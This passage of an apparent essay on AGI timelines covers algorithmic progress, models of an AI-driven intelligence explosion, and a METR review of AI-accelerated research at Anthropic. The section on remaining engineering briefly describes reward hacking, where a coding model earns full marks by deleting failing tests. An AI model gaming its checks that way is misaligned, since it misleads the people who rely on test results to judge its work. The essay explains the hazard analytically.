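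The developmental biologist P. Z. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, objected to the inference itself. He argued that the genome starts a process, and that interactions during development add more and more information. A cell has to read the DNA, proteins have to fold and combine, and neurons have to respond to their neighbors and to the outside world. Similarly, a one-line command can draw a detailed map, but only on a computer that already has the mapping program. An engineer who wanted to grow a brain from its genome would also have to reproduce the chemistry that interprets the genome.

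Kurzweil agreed that an adult brain contains far more information than the genome, and estimated that the brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he explained that the genome specifies processes that begin with a lot of randomness, and that the brain then organizes itself as the person encounters the world. Engineers would therefore need to find only the starting design, and could let a machine learn the rest.

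Even so, the length of a design is a poor guide to how long it takes to find. Einstein's equation E = mc² is five characters long, and physicists needed centuries of work to reach it. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of 25 million bytes, and almost all of them do nothing useful. The genome estimate is good evidence that the initial design of a mind can be manageable in size, but it gives no reason to expect that design by 2030, Kurzweil's date for the software.

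### Programs that nobody writes

Both sides assumed that engineers would have to learn how the brain works. Allen and Greaves thought this would take too long, and Kurzweil thought that better brain scans would make it possible within 25 years. Today's AI developers instead wrote fairly short programs that train a neural network on data, and the network's abilities come from the training.

nanoGPT, a teaching project by former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows how short these programs can be. One file of about 300 lines defines the network, and another of about 300 lines trains it. On eight chips, the code takes about four days to train a model that matches the smallest version of GPT-2. The 600 lines rely on software libraries with millions more, but those libraries handle general tasks such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and none of the code contains rules of English grammar.

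The learned part is much larger. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 billion bytes in a 16-bit format. No programmer chose any of those numbers, and researchers can explain only a small part of what the parameters do. This resembles Kurzweil's idea of a compact design that becomes complicated by learning, although the design came from trial and error in computer science and owed little to brain scans.

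Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computation later overtakes their programs. He names two such methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

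Chess was his first example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. This disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods replaced programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced programs written to look for edges and standard shapes.

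Sutton calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", and concludes that researchers should stop trying to write those contents into programs and build only the methods that can find and capture the complexity. If he is right, the complexity brake may well slow neuroscience for centuries without slowing AI.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Computer vision networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. A network without this knowledge built in would need many more examples to learn it. People also choose the data, label it, and decide what counts as success.

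Sutton's history also has a selection effect. He lists the general methods that won, but other general methods that could also use unlimited computation failed. Lanier noted in 2000 that more than a decade of research into software that evolves by random variation and selection had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that made software in general better. Computation helps only after someone finds a learning method that makes good use of it, and before 2012 few researchers thought that deep neural networks were that method.

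The success of language models still seriously weakens Allen and Greaves's second premise, that nobody could create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have since created software that converses, programs and proves theorems, with little of that understanding. Allen and Greaves could answer that none of this software is AGI yet and that the final steps will require the science. That is possible, but they would have to say which steps, because developers have already used machine learning to take many steps that once seemed to require it.

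### The engineering that remains

The training program is short, but the system around it is large. Sculley and colleagues (2015), engineers at Google, warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data around and connecting components. They also observed that changing anything in such a system changes everything. If an engineer alters how one input is measured, the model may use all the other inputs differently after the next training run.

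Much of this work concerns data. Developers collect text from the web, remove duplicates, spam and private information, and choose how much programming, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. Reinforcement learning needs more preparation, because someone has to build a practice environment for each kind of task and a program that scores the results. If the scoring program for a coding task checks only whether all the tests pass, a model can earn full marks by deleting the tests that fail, and training will reinforce that behavior.

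Training runs on large clusters are also interrupted often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults, during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. This was manageable at that scale because Meta automated nearly all the recoveries, and its engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on a million chips would have one about every three minutes. A ten-minute restart would then usually be interrupted by another failure, so engineers would need to keep the run going while they replaced broken parts.

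Lanier's point about overheads applies to the networks themselves. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million multiplies them by 10,000. Developers have approximations that need less computation but may miss details. This trade-off is one reason a very large working memory is hard to provide.

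Neural networks are harder to make reliable than ordinary software. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it. A neural network has no such line, so the developer has to add training examples or change the scoring, train again, and check whether something else got worse. Neural networks do tolerate small errors better than Lanier's programs did, and a spelling mistake in a request hardly affects them. But a crash is obvious, while a model may produce a plausible wrong answer that nobody notices. Errors also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot catch its own mistakes, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get 99.9% of the steps right.

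Testing gets more expensive as models improve. METR ran short of hard tasks in early 2026, and adding longer ones means paying skilled people to complete them for comparison. If three experts each did 50 week-long tasks at $100 an hour, their time alone would cost $600,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but finding the experts and checking that each task is scored fairly takes months, and the next models may be out by then.

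Managing this complexity takes staff, money and time, and gets harder at larger scale. Complexity can delay a release by a few months, or cause a model that does well on tests to disappoint customers. To delay AGI by decades, it would have to grow faster than developers' ability to manage it, and keep doing so for years. So far developers have kept up, releasing new models every few months while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about a millionfold in ten years.

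### A proof that AGI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make the much stronger claim that no method can learn human-like intelligence from data in a practical amount of time. They support this with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

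They imagine an engineer with every advantage, who can sample as much error-free human behavior as she likes and use any learning method. Each sample is a situation s and a behavior that a human might show in it. Let B be all the possible behaviors and B_s the human-like ones in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition for a random situation:

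probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, which is 20% if 2 of 10 possible behaviors are human-like. The small number ε (epsilon) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. This margin may shrink as situations get longer, but not too fast. The standard is very low, so the theorem implies that even poor imitation is out of reach.

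The proof compares a case in which some short program behaves perfectly with one in which no short program does noticeably better than chance. An earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that using samples to tell these cases apart is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. But with an efficient learner, the engineer could easily tell them apart by testing the program it produces on fresh samples to see whether it beats chance. An efficient learner would therefore provide an efficient method for every problem in NP, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

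"Intractable" here means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If learning took 2ⁿ steps for situations described by n bits, 100 bits (about a dozen letters of text) would require 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. That is six times the largest training run Epoch thought feasible by 2030.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, identifies the proof's error, an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviors. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every distribution that a computer could sample from. But human behavior is only one distribution, or a narrow family of them, and the proof does not establish that it is hard to learn.

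A behavior can be hard to learn from examples even when a short program can produce it. Suppose each situation is a number and the correct behavior is to reply with that number encrypted under a secret key. The program needs only the encryption method and the key to answer perfectly. But the answers look random to anyone without the key, and if the encryption is good, no practical amount of data will help a learner guess the next one. Human behavior is more predictable. People greet each other when they meet, answer questions with relevant information, and usually act similarly in similar situations.

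The proof also uses nothing specific to people. Replace "human-like behavior" with "correct labels for photographs of cats", and the same steps show that learning to recognize cats is intractable. Neural networks learn to recognize them anyway, because photographs of cats have regularities that the networks can exploit. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in general, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points from a real chip-design problem.

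Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that it leads to hard cases. They would also need to account for a learning method's inductive biases, meaning which patterns it tends to find first when several fit the data. A method whose biases suit human language can succeed where an unbiased search through all programs would take impractically long.

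Van Rooij and colleagues regard existing AI systems as decoys that only look human-like. Language models do often make different mistakes from people. But the theorem rules out doing even slightly better than chance, and language models predict human text far better than chance. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer and gives no length at which learning becomes impractical, so strictly speaking, no experiment can contradict it, and it cannot support a forecast.

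AGI also does not have to imitate people. Forecasters' definitions require a system to do the work well, by whatever means. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The theorem does not rule out that some human behavior is too irregular to learn, but anyone who believes this would have to find that behavior and show that office work depends on it.

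### The measured record

AI Impacts reasonably objected that Allen and Greaves's 2011 argument described progress only in words such as "slow" and "irregular", so nobody could judge whether progress would get far enough by a given date. Researchers have since measured gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) studied many image-recognition models and found faster improvement than that. The main estimate for language comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved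 about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

These studies show which methods came to need less compute, but not why. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) investigates the causes. The researchers started with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure based on work by Ho and colleagues, then removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much compute each had saved. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others described in earlier research contributed another factor of less than 10, so the total was below 100.

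Most of the missing gain came from improvements that save more compute at larger scale. The biggest was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers. Suppose, for illustration, that an LSTM's error falls as C^(−0.05) and a transformer's as C^(−0.06), where C is compute. To match a transformer that uses C, the LSTM needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. The transformer therefore saves a factor of about 4 when C is a thousand, 16 when it is a million, and 63 when it is a billion. Counting such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain for the largest models.

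| Study | What was compared | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 1.7x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5x (range 1.4x to 8x) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models | 2.8x (range 1.8x to 5.3x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Largest language models | 2.2x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small language models | Under about 1.5x |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models that were never given the same test. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The benchmark-based estimates matter because prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do, and because the 2012–2023 data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

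Taken at face value, this record counts against the complexity brake. If AI research had kept getting much harder, the yearly gains should have shrunk toward zero. Instead, they have continued for more than a decade at a rate that most industries never reach. Even the lower figure of 2.2x a year would cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 2,700 in ten years.

Two features of the record give Allen and Greaves some support. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains depended heavily on one or two large ideas, with many small refinements in between. This resembles the irregular progress Allen and Greaves described in 2011, and nobody can schedule another advance as large as the transformer. The gains also depended on growing compute, because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM increases with scale. If spending on training runs stopped rising, measured algorithmic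 progress would slow even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

Developers have also needed rapidly growing numbers of AI researchers and amounts of compute for experiments to keep up a steady rate of improvement, which means that each further improvement is harder to find. Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, proposed a simple version of this idea, in which creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, and difficulty perhaps rises as the square of intelligence or faster.

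Naam's square law would slow progress, but only mildly while research effort keeps growing. If effort grows fourfold a year, capability on his scale doubles every year, since 2² = 4. If effort grows only 1.4x a year, capability takes about four years to double. Progress would stop only if research effort stopped. Companies could avoid the slower case by having AI systems do much of the research, if those systems are good enough at it to offset the rising difficulty.

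## Whether AI can do the research and programming itself

If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, a developer could expand its research staff by running more copies of a model, and the supply of skilled programmers would no longer limit the developer. A chip shortage would also do less harm, since much AI research aims to get more from the same hardware. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers at once. If those researchers halve the computation each of them needs, the same chips can run 20,000, and the larger group can look for further reductions.

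In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that such a loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Skeptics often reply that AI could not produce better chips fast enough to drive one. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) hold the hardware fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

They begin with an AI system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They argue that soon after developing one, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would speed up at once, but it would keep speeding up only if each improvement added research capacity faster than the remaining improvements got harder to find.

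### The returns to research

Eth and Davidson weigh these two effects with a single number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. As a formula:

A ∝ R^r

A is software efficiency and R is cumulative research effort. If r is 1, doubling that effort doubles efficiency. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times as much effort.

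Each doubling of A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling also doubles the number of researchers those chips can run. The time for each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 1.2, the work grows 1.78x and the workforce 2x, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last and progress accelerates. When r is 0.7, the work grows 2.69x while the workforce still grows 2x, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last and progress slows. When r is exactly 1, both grow 2x and the pace stays constant.

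The table assumes the first doubling takes two months, a quarter of the eight months typical for language models between 2012 and 2023.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 months | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 29 months | 8.9 years |

Even with r at 0.7, the first three doublings would take a little over eight months, compared with two years at the old pace. A company could therefore make rapid progress for most of a year without starting an explosion, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference until progress slowed.

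With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinite efficiency after about 18 months, which no real process can do. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth of this kind in nature slows long before that and follows an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when AI research would slow in this way, because its automation has only just begun.

### Estimating r

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. In one of their examples, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run an image-recognition program of fixed quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so running efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software has likely improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is likely above 1.

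They are cautious about this because software progress is hard to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations, and efficiency figures don't measure how much more useful this made the model. Leaving out such improvements makes r look lower than it is.

Counting only researchers makes it look too high, because the researchers have also had far more compute for experiments each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

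speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If research staff grow 1.6x a year, as estimated for OpenAI, and experiment compute grows 4x, their combined effect grows about 2.4x. The next table divides the yearly doublings of efficiency by the yearly doublings of effort. Its three rows are Ho and colleagues' low, central and high estimates for language models.

| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | r, counting researchers only | r, counting researchers and compute |
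|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 months | 3.5 | 1.9 |

These values are rough, partly because they combine one company's hiring with the whole field's progress. But changing only the estimate of how fast algorithms improved in the past moves the right-hand column from a clear slowdown to a strong acceleration. Even a perfect theory of the feedback loop couldn't predict its outcome from data this uncertain.

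### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run at once. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labor without adding compute multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. For progress to keep accelerating, r would then have to be above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, but the central estimate is 1.2. AIs doing the research would also run on chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

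Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency also let researchers run twice as many experiments, labor and experiments would grow together and r would again need to be only slightly above 1, so an r of 1.2 would be enough. The central estimate therefore leads to an explosion if the compute needed per experiment falls in step with efficiency gains, and to a slowdown if it doesn't fall at all.

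Some experiments will need less compute each year, such as testing whether a new method matches the previous year's model. But researchers need large training runs to confirm gains that grow with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found were very important in the past. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) leaves open the possibility that the need for these runs could slow automated research considerably.

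The bottleneck also depends on how much of a project researchers spend waiting for experiments. If experiments take up half of the time and nothing shortens them, infinitely fast AI workers could only double the pace. If experiments take up a fifth, the limit is a fivefold speedup. Many researchers could work on something else while they wait, which raises the limit, but only if they have other ideas that don't need the same chips.

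### The length of training runs

Training each new generation of models can take months, so AI systems doing the research might have to wait for their improved successors. Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten the runs as algorithms improve. Suppose a training run takes four months and researchers then make training four times as efficient. The company could train for four months again and get four times the effective compute, train for two months and get twice as much, or match the old model in one month. If it used part of each gain to shorten training, it could release better models at shorter and shorter intervals, although each improvement would be smaller.

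Some software improvements need no new training run. Eth and Davidson also include scaffolding in software. Scaffolding is the programs around a model that let it use tools or divide a job among several copies. A company can use better scaffolding as soon as it is finished.

Anthropic's recent schedule suggests that training time is not yet a tight limit. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three unreleased models in 2026, the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. It may have trained them partly in parallel, and they may share much of their earlier training, so the gaps between them don't show how long it would take to train a new model from scratch.

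### More code and more results

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its employees estimated how much Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output. The median estimate was fourfold, which the company thinks is a little too high.

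Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect total research output. In every model he tried, researchers get more than twice as much done if each line is as useful as one written before 2025. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, a common economic formula implies that eight times the code raises total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is easy to doubt because AI systems often write long code for purposes that nobody would have paid a person to program. If the amount of useful code had only doubled, the same formula would raise total output by a factor of 1.4.

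Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to choose what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If Anthropic's research results rose with its code the way releases did in that study, eight times the code would produce about 1.7 times the results. The comparison is loose, because a company that trains models has different bottlenecks from a typical software project.

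Asking people how much faster they work with AI doesn't answer the question either. METR (2026) warns in a report on an AI use survey that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR (2026) also found, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey gave little evidence about automation because it had too few participants and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if every answer were accurate, a company does not speed up as much as its employees do. If ten programmers finish their work four times as fast but then wait for the same overloaded reviewer, the project barely speeds up.

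### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's report of November 5, 2026, is better evidence, because it compares the models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

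In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what it examined, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past improvements in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, the volume of code, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold increase in the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic had published lower estimates a few weeks earlier in the system cards that accompany its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher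 than the latest of these estimates because METR included newer, unreleased models.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, with other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

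The 1.4x figure for all developers fits the main conclusion least well. METR sees two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The index has other weaknesses. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, rather than messy work with no clear standard. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. But if AI takes over more of the research, the measured rate could soon be too low.

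METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could then disclose only that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information to estimate r or to test whether experiments were slowing the research.

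ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also says the details are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply equally if the hidden evidence were weak.

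The investigation had other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR employee received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so METR had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes a company's redactions.

In a public report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as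 saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

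### How much of the speed-up came from AI

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase (METR's best guess for AI's share), Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI therefore multiplied its pace by about 1.67. This is well below the twelvefold increase in productivity that employees using the best internal model reported in Slack polls, which Infobae says METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

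Tadepalli argues that even METR's 80% is too high, because when AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. If labor and experiment compute both doubled, progress would double under Greenblatt's formula, with labor contributing 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44% for AI. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and sees this as a reason for regulators to limit research compute.

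His argument also affects what the doubling can show about bottlenecks. Davidson wrote two weeks earlier that added labor had sped up research about twofold without compute limiting it, which in his view rules out some economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks. That follows only if growth in compute for experiments didn't speed up as well. If Anthropic bought chips to match its new AI labor, it never tested how much that labor could speed up research without the extra chips.

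Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, the labor raises total research effort, and the effort produces better models. METR's report convinced him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, but only slightly changed his view of the second. He therefore expects AI research to be fully automated considerably sooner than he did before, but considers an intelligence explosion afterward only moderately more likely and "far from inevitable".

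The 1.4x figure for all developers fits Naam's view that Anthropic was largely catching up with its rivals, since a company that is catching up grows faster than the field as a whole. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he also read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat. This is weaker evidence against METR's conclusion than it seems, because an AI assistant can save researchers a lot of time on parts of a task without being able to finish all of it, and Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI this way. But Naam makes a testable prediction that if catching up explains most of the acceleration, Anthropic's growth should fall back toward the industry's rate once it has caught up.

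Most forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd wrote that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

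Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. A loop is self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating without growing supplies of compute and human researchers. METR's later findings don't contradict this conclusion, because Anthropic's supplies of both grew throughout the period METR studied. AI can double the pace of research while r is still below 1, as the burst of progress in the 0.7 example shows. To disprove the conclusion, a company's progress would have to keep accelerating after its compute stopped growing, and no leading developer's compute has stopped growing yet.

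### The work that people still do

Anthropic rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning the model carries the work forward under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates this trend to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. However, Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and the share of tasks is a poor guide to how close the research is to full automation. A company first gives AI the tasks that AI handles best, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

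OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern". It does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI again measured the system's performance itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs help this often saves time, but OpenAI can't run thousands of copies without enough people to supervise them.

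In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI on research with no fixed procedure. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors then rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models.

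METR found much the same division of labor at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. thezvi reports that many people who follow the field now see research taste as the main thing holding AI back, because human researchers still have better ideas about what to try. Programming skill is becoming abundant at these companies, so the main shortage is of people who can tell which experiments are worth running on the available chips.

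## The case that a missing idea is the obstacle

AI companies can produce more code and, within limits, buy more chips. Neither will be enough if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Several prominent researchers believe it does, though they disagree about what is missing.

### World models and planning

Yann LeCun considers LLMs useful and good with sequences of symbols, but does not expect them to lead to real intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks. He later left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, for which he reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

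He objects that a language model predicts what text comes next, while a system that acts has to predict what its actions will do. He wants AI to learn a world model, which takes the present situation and a proposed action and predicts the result. The system could then simulate many plans and carry out the best one. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. One estimates the state of the world from sensors, another proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores how bad each result would be. A short-term memory stores the predictions, and the sixth module adjusts the others for each task.

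Predicting every pixel of a video would be extremely hard and mostly pointless. A driver has to anticipate other cars but not the leaves on the trees. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore turns two successive stretches of video into compact summaries and learns to predict the second summary from the first. If a network gave every video the same summary, its predictions would be perfect but useless, so the training also favors summaries that retain information. Engineers can stack these networks, with the upper ones predicting further ahead in less detail. If a robot were making crêpes, the top level would plan to mix the batter and then fry it, and the bottom level would calculate how to move the ladle.

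*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tested such a stack on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze. A planner with one level succeeded 18% of the time, while one with three levels succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation. The upper levels kept track of the robot's position and dropped the details of its legs. When all three levels had to share one kind of summary, the planner succeeded a little over half as often.

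But adding a fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%. Three levels did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings of that task were too short to train them properly. Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's plans with what real robots had done in videos, but they never let it control a robot. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that a world model could guide a planner only when the target was near the end of the future the model imagined. A planner that looks five steps ahead therefore needs a person or a higher level to supply nearby targets on the way to a distant goal.

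LeCun's approach is promising, but this doesn't show that language models cannot learn the same things. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that they already contain limited world models. On this view, text is only the model's way of communicating, step-by-step reasoning lets it plan further ahead, and JEPA lies at the far end of the same spectrum. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces. But Othello is an easy case, with 64 squares and fixed rules, and a model that can track the board may still be bad at predicting how a wet towel folds.

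LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain around 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2e14 bytes

The largest known training set of 2024 held about 17 trillion tokens, or about 70 trillion bytes at four bytes per token. A child receives more data than that through the eyes, though most of it repeats what came a moment earlier. Children born blind receive almost none of this data and still grow up intelligent, so the volume of visual data cannot be essential to intelligence.

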